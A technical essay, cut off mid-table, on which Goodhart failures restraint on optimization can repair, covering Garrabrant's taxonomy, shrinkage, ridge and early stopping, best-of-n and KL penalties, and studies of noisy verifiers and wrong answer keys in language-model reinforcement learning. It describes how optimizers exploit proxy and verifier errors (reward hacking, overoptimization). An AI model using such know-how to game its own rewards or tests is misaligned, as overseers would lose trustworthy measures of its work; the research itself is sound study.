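# Which Goodhart failures restraint on optimization can and cannot repair

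## What is a proxy, how can it part from its goal, and what counts as restraint?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, schools exist so that children learn, but education authorities collect test scores because they cannot observe learning directly. This usually works well enough because children who understand fractions get higher marks on a fractions test than children who don't. But when an authority ranks schools by their scores, pays teachers by them, or searches five hundred curricula for the one with the highest average, scores rise by more than learning does, and in bad cases learning falls.

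An obvious response is for the authority to optimize less hard, by discounting surprising results, comparing fewer curricula, or stopping schools from changing too much at once. Statisticians have long practised similar restraint through shrinkage (pulling an estimate towards a fixed anchor such as the average), early stopping (ending an optimization before it reaches its maximum) and penalties. They have good evidence that these methods reduce error when the problem is noise in the data. But scores can also mislead because teachers drill exam technique, pupils copy, or the test leaves out half the subject. How much of that can restraint repair, with what drawbacks, and on what assumptions? Many people suspect that when the target itself is wrong, mild optimization only delays the failure.

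### Goodhart's law and four ways to break a proxy

The economist Charles Goodhart, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to collapse when policymakers start using it "for control purposes". Most people know the law in Marilyn Strathern's shorter wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither wording explains how this happens. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety theorist, proposed at least four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post that most later work on the subject borrows from. In what follows, V is the goal and U is the proxy. Height and basketball can illustrate each mechanism.

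| Kind of failure | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | U = V + X, where X is noise. A high U tends to come with a high V and also a high X, so V falls short of U. | Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. |
| Extremal | U and V go together in ordinary cases. Cases with a very large U may be of a different sort. | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. |
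| Causal | V causes U, or some third thing causes both. Raising U by another route leaves V where it was. | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball. |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with a different goal W, knows that U is the target and makes high U coincide with high W. | Aspiring professionals lie about their height. |

(In the causal example the roles swap: height is the goal and skill at basketball the proxy.)

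Garrabrant uses a small model to distinguish regressional from extremal failure, which are easy to confuse. The model starts with two positively correlated normal variables, U and V, and excludes every point outside a large circle around the origin, so U² + V² never exceeds r². We then draw N points from what remains and keep the one with the largest U. As N grows, both U and V at first increase for the selected point. Eventually, the selected point ends up near the rightmost point of the circle, where U equals r and V is zero, which is no better than average. This is extremal failure, because the boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation. Without the circle, V keeps rising with U, though always by less than U does, so only the regressional gap remains.

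A failure is causal if it goes away when the optimizer only selects cases that already have a high U and does nothing to raise U. An authority that looks for high-scoring schools is selecting, whereas a teacher who rewrites the marks in the grade book is intervening, and the marks stop carrying information about learning. The grade book example comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which formally defines the four kinds of failure and splits most of them into subtypes. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the kinds often occur together, as they plainly do in schools.

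*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) argues that regressional failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law. If seven-footers really are better at basketball on average than people of 6′3″, then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone optimized it, and it is no worse at the top of the range, so nothing has collapsed. This seems right as a point about Goodhart's wording. The category is still worth keeping here because statisticians have a worked-out theory of restraint for noise.

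According to the same post, the term "adversarial" is too broad, and it refers to agents while the other kinds refer to statistics. Manheim largely agreed in a reply, adding that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, adversarial failure is more a way of triggering the other three kinds than a fourth mechanism.

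The boundaries between the kinds are also unclear. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* leaves open where to put social power, which makes other people agree with you more often whether or not you are right. Definitions vary between works too. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the four kinds to AI coding agents, defines regressional failure as a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure, which is much closer to what Garrabrant meant by extremal. Because remedies differ by kind, mislabeling a failure can lead to the wrong remedy, so Garrabrant's definitions are safer to use.

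### Errors that more data cures, and errors that it doesn't

A second distinction, between estimation error and misspecification error, applies across the four kinds. Estimation error comes from having too little data. The average test score of a year group of twelve pupils, for example, varies by chance from year to year, and would be steadier with more pupils or more years of data. Misspecification error remains however much data anyone collects, because the target or the model is wrong. If a mathematics test contains no geometry, the scores carry no direct information about geometry, even if a million pupils sit it.

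Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out the standard accounting for a trained model. Let L be the model's loss, or average error, over every case it will meet. Training minimizes the loss on a sample instead. The shortfall of the trained model against the best possible one then splits into three parts:

L(trained) − L(best possible) = [L(trained) − L(best on sample)] + [L(best on sample) − L(best in class)] + [L(best in class) − L(best possible)]

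"Best on sample" is the model in the permitted class with the lowest loss on the sample, and "best in class" is the one with the lowest loss over all cases. The brackets are, in order, optimization error, estimation error and approximation error. Only estimation error comes from having too little data. Approximation error comes from a class of models too narrow to contain the right answer. Maier and colleagues also stress a fault that the equation leaves out, which is that L itself may not be what the developer wants. Approximation error and a wrong L both count as misspecification, because more data would fix neither.

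Maier and colleagues mark all three brackets as never negative, but this is true only of the last two. The first can be negative because the "best on sample" model is best only on the sample. A search that stops before reaching it can find a model that fits the sample worse but does better over all cases, which is why early stopping can help.

They also describe the finite sample as a second source of misspecification, because it defines the objective only for the inputs collected. In one of their examples, a vision model trained on natural photographs learns to associate insects with leafy backgrounds, and fails when an insect appears against something else. Whether this is misspecification or estimation error depends on how people gathered the data. If the photographs are representative of the situations the model will face, the failure is estimation error, and it will fade as a larger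 collection brings in the unusual backgrounds. If the photographer only ever visits meadows, it is misspecification, and more photographs won't fix it.

Overfitting, the most familiar case of estimation error, is also a Goodhart effect. In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) describes training an image classifier. The goal is accuracy on new images, and the proxy is a score on a fixed set of training images. That score also substitutes for accuracy itself, which has no usable gradient for training to follow. Early on, both the training score and accuracy on new images improve. Later, the training score keeps improving while accuracy on new images stalls and then often gets worse. Overfitting strictly means only that the proxy looks better than the goal. Sohl-Dickstein calls the absolute decline in accuracy on new images the "strong version" of Goodhart's law.

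Overfitting does not always get worse as a model becomes more powerful. In Sohl-Dickstein's toy demonstration, three models are fit to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters passes smoothly among the points but misses them. The one with 10 parameters can hit every point only by behaving wildly elsewhere, while the one with 10,000 hits every point and stays smooth. Either a smaller model or a much larger one would therefore have been better than the 10-parameter model.

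Overfitting is only a partial analogy for overoptimization, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where the goal starts to fall. Lambert (2025) contrasts the two in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data. In overoptimization, the optimizer really does get better at the proxy, but the proxy never measured quite the right thing. Similarly, a new exam paper can reveal which pupils memorized last year's answers, but it can't reveal that the exam omits geometry if the new paper omits it too.

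### Three places to hold back

Restraint, in the broad sense, is any deliberate limit on how hard someone fits or pursues a proxy. People call most forms of restraint "regularization," which obscures that the limit can act in three different places.

Restraint can act on the fitting of the proxy. An education authority that pulls the village school's average towards the national average, because twelve pupils are too small a sample to prove much, changes the proxy before using it. Machine learning usually does this by adding a penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes the sample loss plus λΩ, where Ω might be the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the penalty's weight. This restraint ends once the proxy is ready, so the authority can still pursue the corrected scores as hard as it likes.

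Restraint can also act on the search over options. The authority leaves the scores alone but compares five curricula instead of five hundred, or stops looking after a week. Maier and colleagues, who want a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI, suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimize further.

The last place to apply restraint is the distance from a starting point. The authority may consider as many curricula as it wants, but it lets no school change more than a tenth of its timetable. A cap like this forbids larger changes, while a penalty allows them but counts more heavily against a change the larger it is.

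These kinds of restraint are not interchangeable. Correcting the scores does not stop a search through five hundred curricula from settling on an outlandish one, and capping timetable changes does not make the scores less noisy. Early stopping restrains the proxy if it ends the fitting of the proxy early, but restrains the search if it ends the optimization of a finished proxy early. A finding that "regularization helps" therefore means little without knowing what was regularized.

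### The same things in machine learning

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, where experimenters can vary the amount of optimization and measure the results. A model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer, given a prompt. The base policy is the policy before optimization, usually that of a model that can already follow instructions. These experiments mostly use two kinds of proxy.

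A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. Its predictions stand in for human judgment because asking people to judge millions of answers would be too expensive. A verifier is an automatic check that accepts or rejects an answer, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. Verifiers are often safer than reward models, but code can pass the available tests and fail on inputs that the tests leave out. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with such checks in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They show that when a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted wrong one. Training therefore rewards an accepted wrong answer as much as a correct one.

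The simplest way to optimize against either proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that best-of-4 already gave a significant boost in human preference for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, and that best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

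To compare such methods researchers need a measure of how far each has moved the model, and the usual one is KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀, on a given prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Equivalently, draw answers from the new policy and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to them. Identical policies give zero. The figure grows large when the new policy often produces answers that the base policy would almost never produce. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To get a feel for it, suppose someone keeps drawing from the base policy until an answer falls in the best 1 percent. That procedure sits log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the base policy. (People speak of "KL distance", though swapping the two policies changes the value.)

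The KL distance that best-of-n travels is given exactly by log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses as its measure of optimization. Best-of-4 comes to 0.64 nats and best-of-64 to 3.2. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before performance on the goal began to fall, a distance that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach. Limiting n therefore limits distance fairly tightly, but a cap on distance does not limit how long a search continues within it. Equal distances also don't mean equal progress, since OpenAI found best-of-n more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning when the KL budget is small.

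Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so practitioners commonly add one. They maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. A larger β keeps the model closer to that policy. According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still used this penalty in 2026, but many developers of reasoning models had removed it because their runs had grown longer, they wanted the model to explore, and they considered their reward functions less prone to overoptimization. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) likewise describes training against verifiers as often using little or no KL penalty. Whether it is sensible to weaken or drop the penalty depends on what kinds of mistakes the verifier makes and whether the penalty would have prevented them.

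### Two pieces of advice that do not fit

A statistician given noisy scores for five hundred curricula will advise some form of restraint. The top score is probably inflated by luck, so the statistician will recommend adjusting the scores towards the average before relying on them.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's advice for the same situation is still to choose the option with the largest proxy value. Its score will overestimate its goal value, but its expected goal value is still higher than that of any option with a lower score. An optimizer who also wants an accurate forecast can calculate the expected goal value for that score, or check the chosen option against a second proxy with independent errors. None of this involves optimizing less. The post instead lists regularization under extremal failure, along with quantilization (choosing at random from among the better options). For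 that failure, Garrabrant recommends a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to conditions drastically different from those in which the proxy was learned.

Garrabrant thus recommends the statisticians' preferred tool against noise for a different failure, and for pure noise he recommends simply picking the highest score. His co-author Manheim disagrees. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) argues that regressional failure is unavoidable under unconstrained optimization of a fixed metric, and that a safe AI system therefore needs limited optimization power, a metric that adapts under oversight, or both. An authority that followed all three recommendations would shrink its five hundred scores, still pick the highest, and also search less hard.

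## How far does restraint reduce error that comes from noise?

An authority that pulls school scores towards the national average biases them on purpose. Very good schools will tend to come out too low and very bad ones too high. The adjusted scores can still be more accurate, because the adjustment also reduces the effect of luck.

### When a biased estimate is the better one

Suppose a school's true value is V and a test gives U = V + X, where the noise X averages zero. The authority turns U into an estimate T. Over many repetitions of the exercise, T would have some average m, and the error in any one repetition is

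T − V = (T − m) + (m − V)

Square this and average over the repetitions. The cross term disappears because T − m averages zero, which leaves

E[(T − V)²] = (m − V)² + E[(T − m)²]

where E means the average. Expected squared error is therefore bias squared plus variance. Statisticians call this the bias–variance decomposition.

For example, suppose the true value is 4 and the noise variance is 4. The raw measurement has no bias, so its expected squared error equals the variance, 4. Multiplying the measurement by 0.8 shrinks it towards zero. Its average falls to 3.2, so the bias is −0.8 and its square is 0.64. The variance falls to 0.8² × 4 = 2.56. The expected squared error is then 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2, a fifth less than before.

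For a true value V and noise variance σ², the best factor is V²/(V² + σ²), which here is 16/20, or 0.8. Nobody knows V, so in practice people choose the factor by looking at how much scores vary across many schools, or by testing several factors on held-out data. A poorly chosen factor can increase the error. In this example, a factor of 0.8 helps only if the true value lies within 6 of the anchor. If the true value were 10, shrinking would raise the error from 4 to 6.56.

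With 100 measurements instead of one, the variance of their average is 0.04, and the best shrinkage only reduces the error from 0.0400 to 0.0399. In general, the best shrunk estimate from n measurements has an error of σ²/(n + σ²/V²), so shrinkage is worth σ²/V² extra measurements, however many there already are. Here that is a quarter of a measurement, which matters if there is one and not if there are a hundred. If the authority kept the factor at 0.8 after collecting all 100, its error would be 0.67, about seventeen times that of the plain average. Restraint of this kind has to fade as data accumulate. (It also assumes that the noise really does average zero, since an offset shared by every measurement stays in the bias.)

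### Ridge penalties and early stopping

A model with many parameters needs different amounts of shrinkage in different directions of its parameter space. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, minimizes the squared gaps between predictions and data. Its loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The data determine the parameters well in steep directions, but a little noise can move the fitted value a long way in shallow ones. Let s be the curvature in a given direction, and b* the unrestrained least-squares estimate in that direction.

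Ridge regression adds a penalty on squared parameters. Along this direction it minimizes

(s/2)(b − b*)² + (λ/2)b²

Setting the slope to zero gives s(b − b*) + λb = 0, so ridge shrinks the unrestrained value b* to b = b* · s/(s + λ).

Early stopping runs gradient descent from b = 0 and halts it before it reaches b*, without adding a penalty. If the steps are tiny, b moves towards b* at a speed of s(b* − b), so by time t it has covered the fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the distance. In shallow directions, where s is small, this fraction is roughly ts, while ridge keeps roughly s/λ, so the two agree when λ = 1/t. The table compares them for λ = 1 and t = 1.

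| Curvature s | Ridge keeps | Early stopping keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 71% | 92% |
| 10 | 91% | almost 100% |

Early stopping always keeps more of the fit than the other method, by at most about 20 percentage points. Both methods change the fit little in the steep directions and remove most of it in the shallow ones, where noise does the most damage.

Early-stopped descent and ridge also have similar error. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that with t = 1/λ the risk (expected squared error) of early-stopped descent is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge, at any stopping time and without assumptions about the input features. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, studied a version of descent that builds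 up speed as it goes. With t = √(2/λ), they reduced the bound to 1.54. When they tuned both methods optimally and averaged over possible true parameters, the ratio was between 1 and 1.035. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) lists papers on the connection going back to 2007.

Early stopping and a ridge penalty can also substitute for each other. In a simulation with 40 data points and 100 parameters, *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) found that early stopping compensated for a ridge penalty that was too weak, bringing the risk close to that of the best penalty. Early stopping helps less when the penalty is too strong.

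It is less clear whether ridge or early stopping is better when each is tuned optimally. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that in high-dimensional linear models the best ridge penalty can be nearly as efficient as any method could be, while the best early stopping cannot. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that early stopping's kind of regularization dominates explicit penalties. This disagreement matters little for what restraint can repair, because both methods work by discarding what the data determine poorly. If n data points have noise variance σ² and true parameters typically vary around zero with variance τ², the best shrinkage factor along each direction is exactly the ridge factor with λ = σ²/(nτ²). As n grows, λ and the ideal amount of restraint both go to zero.

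### Choosing when the scores are already fixed

Now suppose that the fitting is over. The authority has five hundred curricula with one score each, all equally noisy, and has to pick one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal for an option whose proxy value is u:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

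The identity is exact if V and the noise X are independent and both normally distributed, and approximately true if V is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. If the noise is heavy-tailed instead, a very high score may indicate little except a very large error.

The last fraction in the identity is the shrinkage factor, and it is the same for every curriculum. If true values and noise both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the factor is one half, so a score of 3 predicts a goal value of 1.5 and a score of 2 predicts 1. Shrinkage corrects the forecasts but doesn't change how the curricula rank. Someone who cautiously picks the curriculum that scored 2 over the one that scored 3 therefore loses half a point of expected goal value, with no benefit to offset it.

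Searching less has the same drawback. Under these assumptions, the best of five scores will average 1.64, and the curriculum that earned it will be worth 0.82 on average. With five hundred scores, those averages rise to 4.29 and 2.15. The larger search overstates its winner's value by 2.15 instead of 0.82, but the authority ends up with a much better curriculum.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the optimizer's curse and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So on average the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher if there is any chance of choosing wrongly. *Goodhart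 Taxonomy* lists the curse as a case of regressional failure. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about what values are plausible, which in effect shrinks it, and then to choose the option with the highest result. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero.

When some scores are noisier than others, shrinking them toward the mean can change which option ranks first, as well as correct the forecast. Suppose that true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A village school scores 3 with a noise variance of 4, and a large town school scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. The village school's shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so its score shrinks to 0.6. The town school's is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its score shrinks to 1.6. The village school has the higher raw score, but the town school's expected true value is 1 point higher.

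Garrabrant and the statisticians are both right, but about different situations. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their ranking, so the option with the highest raw score is still the best choice. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option ranks first, and the authority should pick the highest score after shrinking. Choosing an option below the top after shrinking the scores doesn't help in either case.

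Manheim's advice to limit the power of the optimization has a narrower justification. Suppose that one curriculum in a hundred has a score with a noise variance of 100, that the other scores are exact, and that the authority doesn't know to correct for this. If it compares ten curricula, usually none of them will have a noisy score, and it can expect a goal value of about 1.5. If it compares five hundred, about five will have noisy scores, and one of those will probably beat every exact score by luck. The expected goal value then falls to about 0.6, so the smaller search is safer. But an authority that knew which scores were noisy, and shrank those scores toward the mean, could compare all five hundred and expect about 3. Under pure noise, then, searching less is a crude substitute for knowing how reliable each score is, but it is useful when that knowledge is missing, as it often is.

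The identity assumes that each option has its own independent error of the same typical size, so it does not apply to overfitting, where the mistake is choosing the parameter setting with the highest training score. In model fitting, the same noisy data score every parameter setting, and the best-fitting settings include those that match the noise most closely. Ridge and early stopping shrink the shallow directions, where high scores rest on weak evidence, more than the steep ones, so they change the model's predictions as well as its confidence.

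Gao and colleagues' experiments show how to tell when simple noise does not fully explain the error. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, treated its score as the goal, and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts to serve as proxies. As optimization raised the proxy score, the goal score first rose and later fell. According to the identity, it should have kept rising. Gao and colleagues note that either the noise violated the identity's assumptions or another kind of failure occurred.

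For best-of-n sampling, the goal score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy score rose roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the regressional part, the share of the effort that went into selecting noise. The goal score eventually declines because of the β term, which regression to the mean doesn't explain.

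Some of the proxies' error behaved like estimation error. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher goal scores and less overoptimization. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference, but one pass over four times as many helped substantially. The proxies were wrong because they were trained on too few comparisons or were too small, not because of careless labeling, since the large model's preferred answer won every comparison. Such an error looks random across answers but is fixed for any particular answer, so an optimizer can exploit it repeatedly.

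### Random errors in training rewards

An optimizer can't return to errors that the verifier makes afresh each time. In reinforcement learning, these errors are spread over thousands of small updates and can partly cancel. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, samples several answers to the same question and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more likely.

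Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze what happens to GRPO when the verifier makes random mistakes. By noise they mean that it accepts each wrong answer with a fixed probability FP and rejects each correct one with a fixed probability FN. A correct answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − FN, a wrong one with probability FP, and the difference between these is

J = 1 − FN − FP

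On average, the noisy reward is the true reward multiplied by J, plus a constant that subtracting the group's average removes. If p is the model's probability of answering wrongly, training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is. If J is zero the model drifts, and if J is negative it gets worse until it is always wrong. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as J crossed zero. They summarize the effect of noise with positive J as "rate, not fate".

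They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but their equation implies a longer delay towards the end of training. If a model starts out with half its answers right and the verifier's FP and FN are both 25 percent, getting the model's error down to 1 percent takes about five times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and getting it down to 0.1 percent takes about fourteen times as many. With a perfect verifier, the rewards hardly vary once most answers are right, so dividing by their standard deviation amplifies the little signal that remains. False rejections keep the rewards varying, which prevents this amplification. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore end up with a less accurate model.

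Experiments with large amounts of random noise have often found small losses in performance. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the verdict on every answer to a random share of them. With 40 percent of problems reversed, the model peaked at 72.0 percent on a standard test, compared with 75.9 percent for clean rewards and about 5 percent before training. At 50 percent, where J is zero, training collapsed.

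Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar tests on programming problems. Reversing the verdicts on whole groups of answers up to 20 percent of the time reduced performance by less than 1 percentage point on average, though the confidence interval at 20 percent includes a loss of almost 3. A reversal flips the sign of every answer's advantage, meaning its score relative to the group. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the clean one. Whole-group reversals do so little harm because the average advantage keeps the correct sign as long as q is below one half.

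Lv and colleagues thought that reversing verdicts on individual answers would matter even less, but Plesner and colleagues found the opposite. When they reversed 10 percent of individual answers, their main model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10 percent of groups lowered it only to 0.891. The result for individual reversals rests on two runs, but the comparison suggests that the damage can't be predicted from the error rate alone.

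The 72 percent may also overstate how well the model tolerates wrong verdicts. When Lv and colleagues rewarded it just for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, it peaked at 70.2 percent. So most of the climb from 5 percent didn't depend on knowing which answers were right, and only the last few points tested the model's tolerance for wrong verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, tolerated noise much less well. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that it collapsed with verdicts reversed on only 30 percent of questions, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts nothing worse than a delay. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the tolerance may be partly specific to Qwen.

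### What restraint does to random reward noise

The "rate, not fate" result assumes that training is unrestrained. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) add the usual penalty on KL divergence from the base policy and prove that training then settles at a strictly lower accuracy with noisy rewards than with clean ones, however long it runs. Random noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the trained policy stays closer to the base policy.

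If a model starts at 20 percent accuracy and the same verifier has false positive and false negative rates of 25 percent, the formula predicts that with a strong penalty (β = 1) the model reaches 68 percent on clean rewards but only 41 percent on noisy ones. With a penalty a quarter as strong, it reaches almost 100 percent on clean rewards and 96 percent on noisy ones. The noise halves the signal, and halving the strong penalty to match raises the noisy result to 65 percent. So for random verifier errors, this form of restraint repairs nothing and turns a delay in learning into a permanent loss of accuracy. A developer who keeps the penalty for other reasons should weaken it when the verifier is noisy, at least if the errors are random.

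Clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy, may be more useful. Gupta and Joshi report that random reversals lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in runs without clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline's score by about 6 points.

Averaging deals with the noise more directly. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that in REINFORCE, the simplest method of this family, reward noise that averages zero does not change the expected update. It only adds variance, by an amount that is at most inversely proportional to the number of sampled runs. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias in the rewards. For a fixed labeling budget, paying twice as much per label is better if it cuts the noise variance by more than half. If it cuts the variance by less than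 half, buying more of the cheaper labels is better.

Averaging over more samples also has limits. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* directly tests "rate, not fate" on two small Qwen models solving grade-school mathematics. The experimenters added random errors to the rewards and increased the number of answers sampled per question. Returns diminished sharply, and much more computation did not close the gap to training with clean rewards. One likely reason is that extra samples reduce the variance of each update but do not change J, so the average signal stays weak. The test varied samples per question, so it does not show whether much longer training would have closed the gap.

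It also found that false rejections hurt faster than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. Gupta and Joshi report that their model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Nobody seems to have explained the difference.

Someone who knows a verifier's error rates can correct the average reward by calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) model the verifier as a random channel with separate rates for false acceptance (FP) and false rejection, and derive two corrections. The first subtracts FP from the noisy reward and divides by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The result equals the true reward on average, but it varies widely when J is close to zero. The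 second correction needs only the false-rejection rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second, smaller verifier.

Cai and colleagues' results don't fit neatly with the claim that noise only slows learning. Gupta and Joshi list the uncorrected runs from that study among those that ended at lower accuracy. One model also lost ability outside the training task, and its score on a science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Some of the errors in these experiments depended on the format of the answer, so they weren't purely random.

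### When the answer key is wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this kind of training does not tolerate noise, by which they mostly mean wrong reference answers. Their main dataset pairs mathematics problems with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had produced. Earlier researchers had trained on this dataset, assuming that every answer was wrong, and lost little accuracy. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of the answers were correct. After they removed these, training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave accuracy 8 to 10 points below training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

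Unlike random error, a wrong answer key produces the same error consistently. If the key lists 12 but the correct answer is 15, the verifier always accepts 12 and rejects 15, so more samples only reinforce the mistake. When the wrong keys come from errors the model already tends to make, the model also finds them easily. In Zhu and Kang's runs, it earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong keys than on correct ones.

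Zhu and Kang disagree with Lv and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points with half of the answer keys wrong, while Lv and colleagues' model lost about 4 points on the same test with verdicts reversed on 40 percent of questions. With a tenth of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's models lost an average of 1.5 points across tests. At very high error rates, wrong keys do less harm than reversed verdicts. Reversing every verdict would make J equal to −1 and should drive accuracy to zero, whereas a wrong key still rejects most of the other wrong answers. Lv and colleagues call a loss of this size robustness and Zhu and Kang call it destructive, but their measurements are compatible. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion, arguing that the two groups studied different kinds of noise.

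Zhu and Kang's stronger objection is that random reversals don't represent real verifiers well, because most verifiers apply fixed rules and so repeat their mistakes. They checked 600 training examples from a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that human annotators had made mistakes in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The annotators' mistakes didn't come from the models, so errors can reduce accuracy without matching a model's tendencies.

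The remedies for random noise also failed on wrong keys. Zhu and Kang tried Cai and colleagues' correction with the true error rates supplied, and it gave no consistent improvement. They also tried early stopping in a variant where the keys were random numbers. Because pilot runs had collapsed, they stopped training after two passes through the data, but the models still finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below where they started. Of the remedies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only checking and replacing the labels worked against wrong references.

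## Does restraint help when a proxy fails at extreme values?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the goal score most likely fell eventually because of extremal failure, meaning that the proxy worked within the range of cases its training data covered but broke down beyond it. Restraint can prevent this failure by keeping the optimizer inside the reliable range, but only if someone knows roughly where that range ends.

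### Two ways to leave the reliable range

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal failure. In the first, model insufficiency, the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the proxy is built on a simplified version of that relationship that is accurate only near the data. Suppose that h hours of homework a week raise learning by h − 0.01h³ points, and that schools currently set between zero and two hours. In that range the cubic term never exceeds 0.08 points, so an authority that fits a straight line will conclude that each hour adds about one point. If it then maximizes the line, it will set as much homework as the week allows. But learning peaks at about 5.8 hours, falls back to its level without homework at 10, and gets worse from there.

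The second route is a change of regime, where the proxy may be exactly right in the ordinary range but a different process takes over outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples from the weather. A gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, which changes the relationship between measured wind speed and wind damage. The relationship between height and wind speed also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the atmosphere directly affected by the ground.

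Staying close to familiar conditions avoids both failures, but data from those conditions can help find the limit in only one case. Very precise data on schools that set two hours or less would eventually reveal the cubic term, but no number of readings from below the boundary layer would show what the wind does above it.

### How a good proxy runs into a boundary

In Garrabrant's circle model, there is little warning before the proxy fails. If the two normal variables, U and V, each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a circle of radius 3 excludes only the extreme points, fewer than 3 percent of the total.

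| Proxy score U | Average goal V at that score | Share of points with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 in 7 |
| 2.1 | 1.45 | 1 in 130 |
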